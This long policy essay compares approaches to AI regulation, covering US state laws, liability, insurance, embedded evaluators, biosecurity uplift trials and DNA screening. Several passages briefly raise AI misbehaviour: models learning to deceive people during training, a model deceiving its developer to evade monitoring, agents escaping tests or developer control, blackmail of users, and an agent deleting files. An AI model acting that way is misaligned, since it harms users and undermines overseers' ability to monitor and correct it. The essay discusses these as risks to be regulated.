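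Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business that advertises a vacancy on social media. The site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, which affects who applies, so the business might have to write an impact assessment before posting it. It might also need one if it used a language model to draft the job description. The example is somewhat exaggerated, because by their own account the bill exempted users that the federal Small Business Administration classes as small. A larger firm would still have faced paperwork for a routine task. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such rules to deter some firms from using AI and to make others leave every decision about it to senior managers, although new technologies spread best when many people experiment with them.

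Texas abandoned HB 1709 and later in 2025 passed a narrower law, which mainly bans AI systems intended to cause certain harms, such as unlawful discrimination.

Colorado enacted a broad law regulating uses of AI in May 2024, but it never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler, and the attorney general then said he would not enforce it that summer while the state prepared a replacement. The AI company xAI challenged the law in court. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which had passed the state Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the decision to scale back the law to concern about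 overregulation, which also motivated the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws.

Colorado's new law starts on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. It covers software that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The developer must describe the software's intended uses, types of training data and known limitations. If the software contributes to a rejection, the person affected must receive a plain explanation of its role within 30 days and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give the company 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected.

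The job advertisement would no longer cause trouble under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which excludes advertising and search from the decisions it covers and exempts tools used only to draft or summarise information for human review. Better drafting could therefore fix that part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint. But legislators also removed the impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination (Morrison Foerster, 2026). If a hiring tool rejects an applicant because of a foreign name, the applicant will be entitled to an explanation, but the law does not require anyone to have tested the tool for that bias. The law also exempts general chatbots if their makers do not market them for the decisions it covers and their terms forbid that use, much as the EU's law does.

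Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that some dangers arise during training, a problem that better drafting of rules on use would not solve. A model might learn to deceive people before any customer receives it. The customer would have little ability to detect or correct this, and might be the first victim. Regulating users makes little sense if the danger is that a model will blackmail them. Legislators would also have to predict how people will use a technology whose uses keep multiplying.

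### The three laws on large developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 put most of their duties on large companies. New York's law began as a rule about models that used the same two tests as SB 1047, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Amendments then brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the Illinois law is largely modelled on the other two.

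| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

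All three laws still contain a compute threshold. A "frontier developer" is one that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. The New York and Illinois definitions count computing for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which settles one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's questions. They don't mention computing used for reasoning when a model answers a question.

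Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with weapons such as biological ones, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The framework must cover internal use and the security of unreleased weights. Developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. The new laws set no level of safety that a model must reach, so they avoid the complaint critics made about SB 1047, that it applied strict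 standards to basic tasks. A developer chooses its own thresholds, and the state can fine it for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to keep its promises vague.

New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly lists the company's addresses, owners and contacts, and neither law lets officials reject it because a model is dangerous, so the requirement resembles a licence only in form. In Illinois, the penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day.

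The deadlines for reporting incidents are also less demanding than they look. Under both the Illinois act and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026 would probably not have qualified. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to tell state officials, not the Australian agency.

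The fines are small too. The maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, compared with 3% under the EU's AI Act. Publicity may matter more to these companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together already set a national standard in practice, since the leading developers will operate in all three states.

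### Should spending decide who is covered?

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and remove the model from the test for who is regulated. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies with banks, whose products depend on how the bank behaves every day. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve it as a product. A popular AI system needs continuous attention, as a bank does, because attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards.

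Some of the dangers Ball and Ramakrishnan describe do not come from any single model. A spy could steal a training method, or an employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. A weak model with secret biological data could become dangerous when a stronger model uses it. Rules for the whole company can cover all of these. They also avoid disputes about which update creates a "new" model, since the company could report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in any of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be, from disclosure to constant supervision like that of a nuclear plant.

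A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and there are so few companies at the frontier that the split would be easy to notice.

Small developers are a more serious problem for a spending rule. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model might spend only a few thousand dollars. The rule would also miss most of the websites that produce fake nudes. It could cover foreign developers that spent enough, but an American regulator would struggle to check Moonshot's accounts or inspect its offices in China. Open models follow closed ones so quickly that the rule might cover the first companies to reach a dangerous ability but miss others that reach it within months.

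Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their spending rule could miss dangerous models behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to this. They mention restricting possession of models, but they worry about personal liberty and doubt that restrictions would work for long without international coordination. They have more confidence in protecting critical infrastructure. Their case for covering the largest companies still holds, because those companies are likely to meet new dangers first and can warn everyone else, but it doesn't show that a spending rule can replace rules on products or uses.

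The states' revenue test has a gap that a spending test would close. A start-up with billions from investors but no product could train one of the world's most capable models without counting as a large developer. In New York and Illinois, it would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about a released model. But it would not need a safety framework, and the main fines apply only to large developers.

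### When rules bind only one company in the chain

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a game between a "generalist", which makes a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", which adapts it. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to divide the revenue. Next, the generalist builds the model to safety level *β*₀, and the specialist raises that level to *β*₁ and sells the product. If either company refuses to take part, both earn nothing.

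In the simplest version, their profits are:

Generalist: *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²

Specialist: (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

Here *δ* is the generalist's share of the revenue, *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ determine the two companies' costs. The costs are squared because each further improvement is more expensive than the last. If *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the companies always split the revenue equally, the model gives these results:

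| Minimum safety | *β*₀ | *β*₁ | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the generalist only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.49 makes the product slightly less safe than the 0.50 it reaches without any rule. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it stops working on safety, losing 0.005 in revenue but saving 0.0625 in costs. The specialist does all the safety work and earns almost nothing. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the specialist alone has the same effect, so safety can fall by up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the game, some weak minimum lowers safety however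 the companies share the revenue, as long as each gets something. A minimum above the unregulated level cannot lower safety.

Rules for both companies can leave both better off, because each would gain if the other did more, but without a rule neither can rely on the other's promise. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some companies ask for regulation. Anthropic welcomed the Illinois audits, but the statement WAND reported suggests a different motive. The company said the law turned practices that leading laboratories already followed into a baseline for every developer, which would stop competitors from saving money by doing less.

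The game generously assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, that the regulator can measure safety, and that the specialist can make up for anything the generalist leaves undone. If a model learned in training to deceive people, the specialist probably could not repair it, so a rule for specialists alone might do worse than the game predicts. The game supports regulating both companies, but the state laws only partly do this. The laws on large developers cover catastrophes, while Colorado's covers decisions about individuals. None of them requires the maker of a general-purpose model to test it for bias in hiring.

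### Inspectors inside the companies

A law that regulates companies needs someone to check what they do. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as a step beyond relying on developers' reports about themselves. Some developers have also begun to give outside evaluators access voluntarily. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of the company's employees, and compared them to resident bank examiners. In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

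The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, keeps examiners at the largest ones all year. The new AI inspectors have less power:

| Inspector | Chosen by | Access | What happens to the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examiners | The government | Any of the bank's records | Usually confidential, but the agency can order changes, impose fines or remove executives |
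| METR at Anthropic | The company | Similar to an employee's | METR publishes them, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| OpenAI's assessors | The company | An agreed scope for each | They publish them, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | The company | Whatever the audit reasonably requires | The company publishes a summary and a redacted report |

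METR can tell the public more than a bank examiner can, but it cannot make Anthropic stop a training run. The arrangement is also voluntary, so Anthropic can end it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

Illinois developers will have to be audited, but they will choose and pay the auditor, as the breast implant maker PIP did. The law forbids the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other or making payment depend on the result. But an auditor who wants more work still has a reason to be lenient. The developer may forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. State officials normally receive only the redacted report. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the act and its own framework, so a company could pass with a framework that required very little.

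The White House has arranged audits too, under a voluntary accord signed in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before the standards exist. Amazon, which makes the best American open model, is not among the six. Unlike bank examiners, these auditors will work for the companies. The accord is also not a law, so a court could not enforce it against a company that withdrew.

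Another proposal is to make each developer run a safety management system, as the FAA requires of airlines. An airline names an executive responsible for safety, looks for hazards, decides how to control them, checks whether the controls work and trains staff to report problems. The FAA then inspects that system as well as the aircraft. The frameworks in the state laws contain parts of such a system. This approach suits AI because the developer can apply the same procedures to a new model or to an agent still in training. Bank examiners judge a bank's management and controls, but they also read a sample of its loan files. An AI inspector would similarly need to run tests and read a sample of the records, because a developer may have good written procedures that its staff mostly don't follow. In February 2024 an expert panel reported to the FAA that Boeing's safety management procedures did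 not ensure that all employees understood their part in them.

New York is well placed to build a system closer to bank examination. Its new AI office sits in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, and the developers will pay its costs, as banks do for their supervisors. So far the RAISE Act provides for reports to the office but not for regular inspections. Adding inspectors would help only if the office also acted on what they found. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. In its own review, the Federal Reserve concluded that the supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

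## Catastrophic and hard-to-observe harms: where outcome inspection fails

Supervisors try to act before a bank fails, partly because a failed bank cannot repay everyone it owes. The alternative is to wait until a company does harm and let the victims sue, which is outcome inspection in its purest form. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). He identified four things that determine which works better:

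| | Lawsuits after harm work better if | Rules before harm work better if |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The company understands its risks better than a regulator could | The regulator understands them better |
| Ability to pay | The company could pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed everything the company owns |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims would notice the harm and know whom to sue | Victims would not notice, or could not prove the cause |
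| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so the courts seldom have to act | Checking every company costs little |

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell gives the example of someone who chops down a tree that hits a neighbour's garage. That person knows more about the tree than any official and can usually pay for the damage, and the neighbour knows whom to sue. He contrasts this with nuclear accidents and exposure to asbestos, which can do more damage than a company could pay for or cause illnesses that victims cannot trace to their source.

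AI developers usually know their models better than officials do, which is a reason to rely on lawsuits. An intelligence agency, however, may know more about who is trying to build a weapon. Lawsuits may also fail because a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns, and some other harms are so hard to notice that nobody would sue.

### What a catastrophe would cost the developer

Shavell's model shows how much a company would spend on safety if lawsuits were its only reason to be careful. Let *x* be its spending on precautions, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *h* the harm, *y* what the company owns and *q* the chance of a successful lawsuit. The company chooses *x* to minimise

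*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Society would want it to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, which counts all of the harm.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, the developer has $10 billion in assets, and a lawsuit would have a one in two chance of success. The developer would then expect to pay $5 billion after a catastrophe. A precaution that cut the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% would save society an expected $500 million a year (0.5% of $100 billion), but would save the developer only $25 million (0.5% of $5 billion). If the precaution cost $100 million a year, its benefit to society would be five times its cost, but the developer would lose $75 million a year by taking it.

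A catastrophe ten times as large would not change the developer's calculation, because the developer would still have only $10 billion to lose. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about an AI system that kills a million people, arguing that once the damages would bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. Executives may care for other reasons, and some developers are richer. Alphabet, for example, could probably pay $100 billion.

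Shavell also worked out when to combine lawsuits with regulation. In his example, an accident would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the company. The regulator does not know which companies are the most dangerous, so it must require the same spending on precautions from all of them. If there were no lawsuits, the best requirement would be $86.12. With lawsuits, the results are:

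| What each company owns | Chance of a lawsuit | Better, if used alone | Best requirement, if combined with lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Lawsuits | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Lawsuits | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the last row, lawsuits add nothing, because no company would spend more than the regulator already requires. The AI developer above has the same chance of being sued, and its assets would cover a much smaller share of the possible harm, so under this model precautions would depend almost entirely on the regulator. But the model assumes that the regulator knows the average harm and how far each precaution reduces the risk, and nobody knows either of these for an AI catastrophe.

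### How long a clean record would have to be

Experience would not supply these numbers in time. Showing with 95% confidence that a system's yearly risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 system-years without a catastrophe, by the same formula that gave the mileage for driverless cars. A system-year is one system in use for one year, so ten companies with one system each would need about 300 years.

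Counting every copy of a model separately would make the total operating time grow faster, but the copies share the same weights and faults, so a thousand copies running for a year are not a thousand independent trials. Each new version would also need its own record, as it would for driverless cars.

Shorter records are very weak evidence. If ten companies each run a system for three years without a catastrophe, the yearly risk for each system could still be as high as 9.5%, even after 30 system-years. So a clean record over the next few years would be consistent with either a negligible or an intolerable risk of catastrophe. It also could not confirm that the developer's precaution had halved the risk.

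Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, conclude that prevention is more valuable when a harm is hard to reverse or happens too fast for a response. They add that prevention requires predicting the harm, which is difficult for a technology with so many uses, and that rules written in advance may be too broad. Responding afterwards lets society learn from the harm, but only after the victims have suffered it.

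### Can AI help novices make biological weapons?

AI regulators discuss epidemics more than any other catastrophe, and an epidemic would be hard to deal with through the courts. The attacker would probably have little money to compensate victims. If the attacker had consulted several chatbots, some textbooks and a video site, victims would also have little proof of which company's help had mattered. Researchers therefore study how much AI helps people with related but harmless work.

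*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safeguards switched off. Nobody taught either group what to do.

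Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

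The trial had too few successes to be conclusive. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would succeed. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by a researcher on the trial, says the result surprised many experts.

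A November 2026 reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues), suggests that the models were part of the problem. It looked at a task for which participants first had to choose materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. According to their notebooks, only 29 of them went on to use a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The models had frequently given wrong advice, so a lack of practical skill explains less of the failure than it first seemed. The models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

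AI already helps more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to work on difficult biology problems. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, puts the scores at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, a somewhat smaller ratio, and notes that overall competence was still low.

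The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares) also concludes that AI helps mainly with digital tasks, while physical work remains a substantial barrier. It warns against generalising from one kind of user. A novice may lack the skill to use good advice, while an organised group can combine it with its members' skills and equipment. Trials with novices therefore can't show how much AI would help such a group.

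According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold effect. Such outbreaks have almost no track record on which to base an estimate, but a regulator who waited for better evidence might not get it until an outbreak had happened.

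### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to make a virus from a genetic sequence needs physical DNA, which laboratories commonly order from commercial suppliers. Pathogen licences focus on laboratories that hold dangerous material, but someone who orders DNA this way does not need to get any from them. Chan and colleagues therefore call DNA synthesis a critical control point between digital design and physical harm. A supplier can check an order regardless of which AI model the customer used, including one with open weights.

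On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal funding for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that make DNA in laboratories will have to refuse any job the screening software has not authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and violators could lose federal funding for up to five years.

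Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. Two bills in Congress could close this gap. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American synthetic DNA companies signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. The Foundation for American Innovation helped organise the letter and describes it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI developers have an obvious interest in a safeguard that another industry operates, but the DNA makers' support suggests that the cost is tolerable.

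An American law could have some effect abroad, because foreign suppliers may adopt its rules to keep their American customers, as Hopkins (2026) notes in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. A harder problem is that many screening systems look for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI can help design sequences that look different but keep a dangerous function. NIST plans to test the screening software and the suppliers by trying to get past them. An agency can repeat these tests as often as it likes without waiting for an attack.

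Screening is probably the best safeguard against this catastrophe, because it does not depend on predicting a model's output. It does not cover natural sources of pathogens, and it has no equivalent for cyberattacks, which need no delivery of materials.

### Harm that appears only in data on many people

Some harms happen every day but are hard for the victims to detect. Suppose an employer's software invites 10% of applicants from one group to an interview, but only 8% of equally qualified applicants from another. Of every 100 people in the second group, 92 are rejected, and 90 of them would have been rejected even without the bias. None of the 92 can tell whether bias was the reason. An investigator would need about 3,200 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual significance level.

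In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues reported a bias of this kind in American health care. They examined the records of nearly 50,000 patients at a hospital that used software to select people for extra care. The software used the predicted cost of a patient's treatment as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

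A patient could not have discovered this from their own treatment. The researchers found it because they had both the software's scores and the medical records of everyone it had scored. Once found, the harm was also easy to reduce. When the researchers worked with the software's maker to predict illness as well as cost, the bias fell by 84%.

A regulator requiring such tests would have to decide what counts as fair. Curl and Rozenshtein cite at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. They also point out that the alternative to software is often a human decision-maker, who has biases too. Companies should still measure what their software does despite these problems, and they can test hiring software before selling it, without waiting for someone to lose a job.

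Psychological harm from chatbots is harder to prove. Several families have sued chatbot companies, alleging that the chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides. Curl and Rozenshtein explain that addiction is hard to distinguish from heavy use, that many things affect a person's mental health, and that the companies often have sole control of the data that might show harm.

Fang and colleagues ran one of the larger experiments, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), which Curl and Rozenshtein cite. For four weeks, 981 people used a chatbot, randomly assigned to text or different kinds of voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, and lonely people may have chosen to talk to the chatbot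 more, so this result can't show that heavy use made anyone lonely.

A regulator could learn more by requiring companies to share usage data with independent researchers, or to test design changes on randomly chosen groups of users and report the effects on wellbeing. Outcome inspection can therefore work for hidden harms, but not if it relies on complaints.

### Licences cannot point to a better record

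Experience cannot prove that either outcome inspection or possession licensing prevents catastrophes, though people who favour licensing sometimes treat the limits of inspection as an argument for licences. Even if nobody has used material from a registered American laboratory in an attack since Congress required registration in 2002, those 24 years would still be compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 12%. We also would not know what the risk would have been without the register.

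The argument for licences has to rest on how they work. Fewer holders mean fewer opportunities for theft or misuse, and a regulator can refuse access before any harm happens. This is reasonable when one mistake could be irreversible, but it depends on assumptions about who is dangerous, which can be wrong. For example, the FBI concluded that an approved insider sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

Regulators can at least test the parts of a licensing scheme without waiting for a catastrophe. GAO used fake companies and forged licences to find weaknesses in the control of radioactive materials that could be used in a dirty bomb. An AI regulator could similarly hire people to try to steal model weights or open an account under a false identity.

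Licensing does little about hidden harm, because the companies that cause it would usually qualify for a licence. The hospital in Obermeyer and colleagues' study was a legitimate user of the software, and discrimination could occur without anyone there intending it. A licence could require its holder to measure bias, but a product rule could require the same of everyone.

### Near misses and capability tests

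Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so regulators can learn from them sooner. The yearly rate of catastrophes equals the rate of near misses multiplied by the chance that a near miss turns into a catastrophe. If AI agents escape from tests 20 times a year, and one escape in 1,000 would end in catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 2%; if the chance is one in 10,000, the risk is about 0.2%. Good reporting can establish the number of escapes, but regulators would still have to guess the chance that an escape ends in catastrophe.

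Reports are still useful for finding and fixing causes. American aviation has had a confidential reporting system since 1976. NASA runs it so that pilots do not have to report to the agency that punishes them, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. AI has no equivalent, and the new state laws leave out most near misses, since an escape counts only if it leads to death or injury. Voluntary disclosures are hard to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Without more details, outsiders cannot judge how close this came to causing harm.

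Courts could also make near misses expensive. Noema proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for risks too large to insure. If a court decided that a minor accident had a one-in-fifty chance of becoming the $100 billion catastrophe, it could add $2 billion to the damages, which the developer in the example could pay. This would give the developer a reason to prevent the catastrophe while it still had money to lose. But the court would have to estimate the same unknown probability, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. For a minor accident, that limit would keep them far below $2 billion.

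Capability tests can show, without an accident, that a model has crossed a line, such as giving better advice on laboratory problems than experts do. Chan and colleagues cite a test in which the best model scored 43.8% and virologists scored 22.1% in their own areas of expertise. Yet the 2025 trial found that novices with similar models struggled in the laboratory, so a high score justifies caution but does not measure risk. Trials with people are more realistic but slow. Hong and colleagues published theirs six months after it ended, and by then developers had released newer models.

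Tests of the newest models still rely heavily on substitutes for laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one test in which GPT-6.2 Astra carried out a laboratory workflow in simulation, and another in which a model predicted the results of 21 unpublished experiments. A low score is also less reassuring for a model with open weights. The developers of one biological model left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but Chan and colleagues report that other researchers restored some of the missing ability by fine-tuning it. Capability tests are therefore good for deciding which models need stricter controls, but they can't show that a model is safe.

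### How far mandatory insurance would go

If the law made the developer in the example buy insurance for the full $100 billion, the company's limited assets would no longer matter. The insurer would expect to pay $50 billion after a catastrophe, since half the lawsuits would still fail. Halving the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% would then cut a fair premium by $250 million, ten times what the precaution was worth to the developer without insurance.

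Weil and Arnold (2025) point out that insurance is unlikely to work without liability, because an insurer that never has to pay has no reason to demand precautions. The insurer must also be able to tell whether a precaution works, but it has no more experience of AI catastrophes than the regulator. It would probably not offer $100 billion of cover. American law covers nuclear accidents through private insurance and a pool that all reactor owners pay into after an accident, which together provide about $16 billion. If the AI developer had that much cover on top of its own $10 billion, the precaution would be worth $65 million a year to it and its insurers, still far below the $500 million it is worth to society.

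Insurers have been withdrawing from AI coverage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. A law requiring coverage that no insurer sells would ban the activity. If only a few insurers sold it, they would in effect decide who could develop AI, much as a licensing agency would.

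Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* offers a more hopeful view of insurance. In the 2010s, insurers became nervous about covering cyberattacks, and precautions such as multi-factor authentication became standard as a result. Cyberattacks happen often enough for insurers to learn which precautions reduce claims. Insurance could also make precautions standard for frequent, traceable AI failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. It would do less about hidden harms, because people do not file claims for harms they do not know about.

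Even perfect insurance would leave some safety work undone. If one developer discovers how to make models more reliable, its competitors can often copy the method, so each has a reason to let the others pay for the research. A writer for LawAI who wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance concedes that it is poorly suited to funding such public goods. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, would rely more on transparency requirements, which could also give insurers and courts some of the information they lack.
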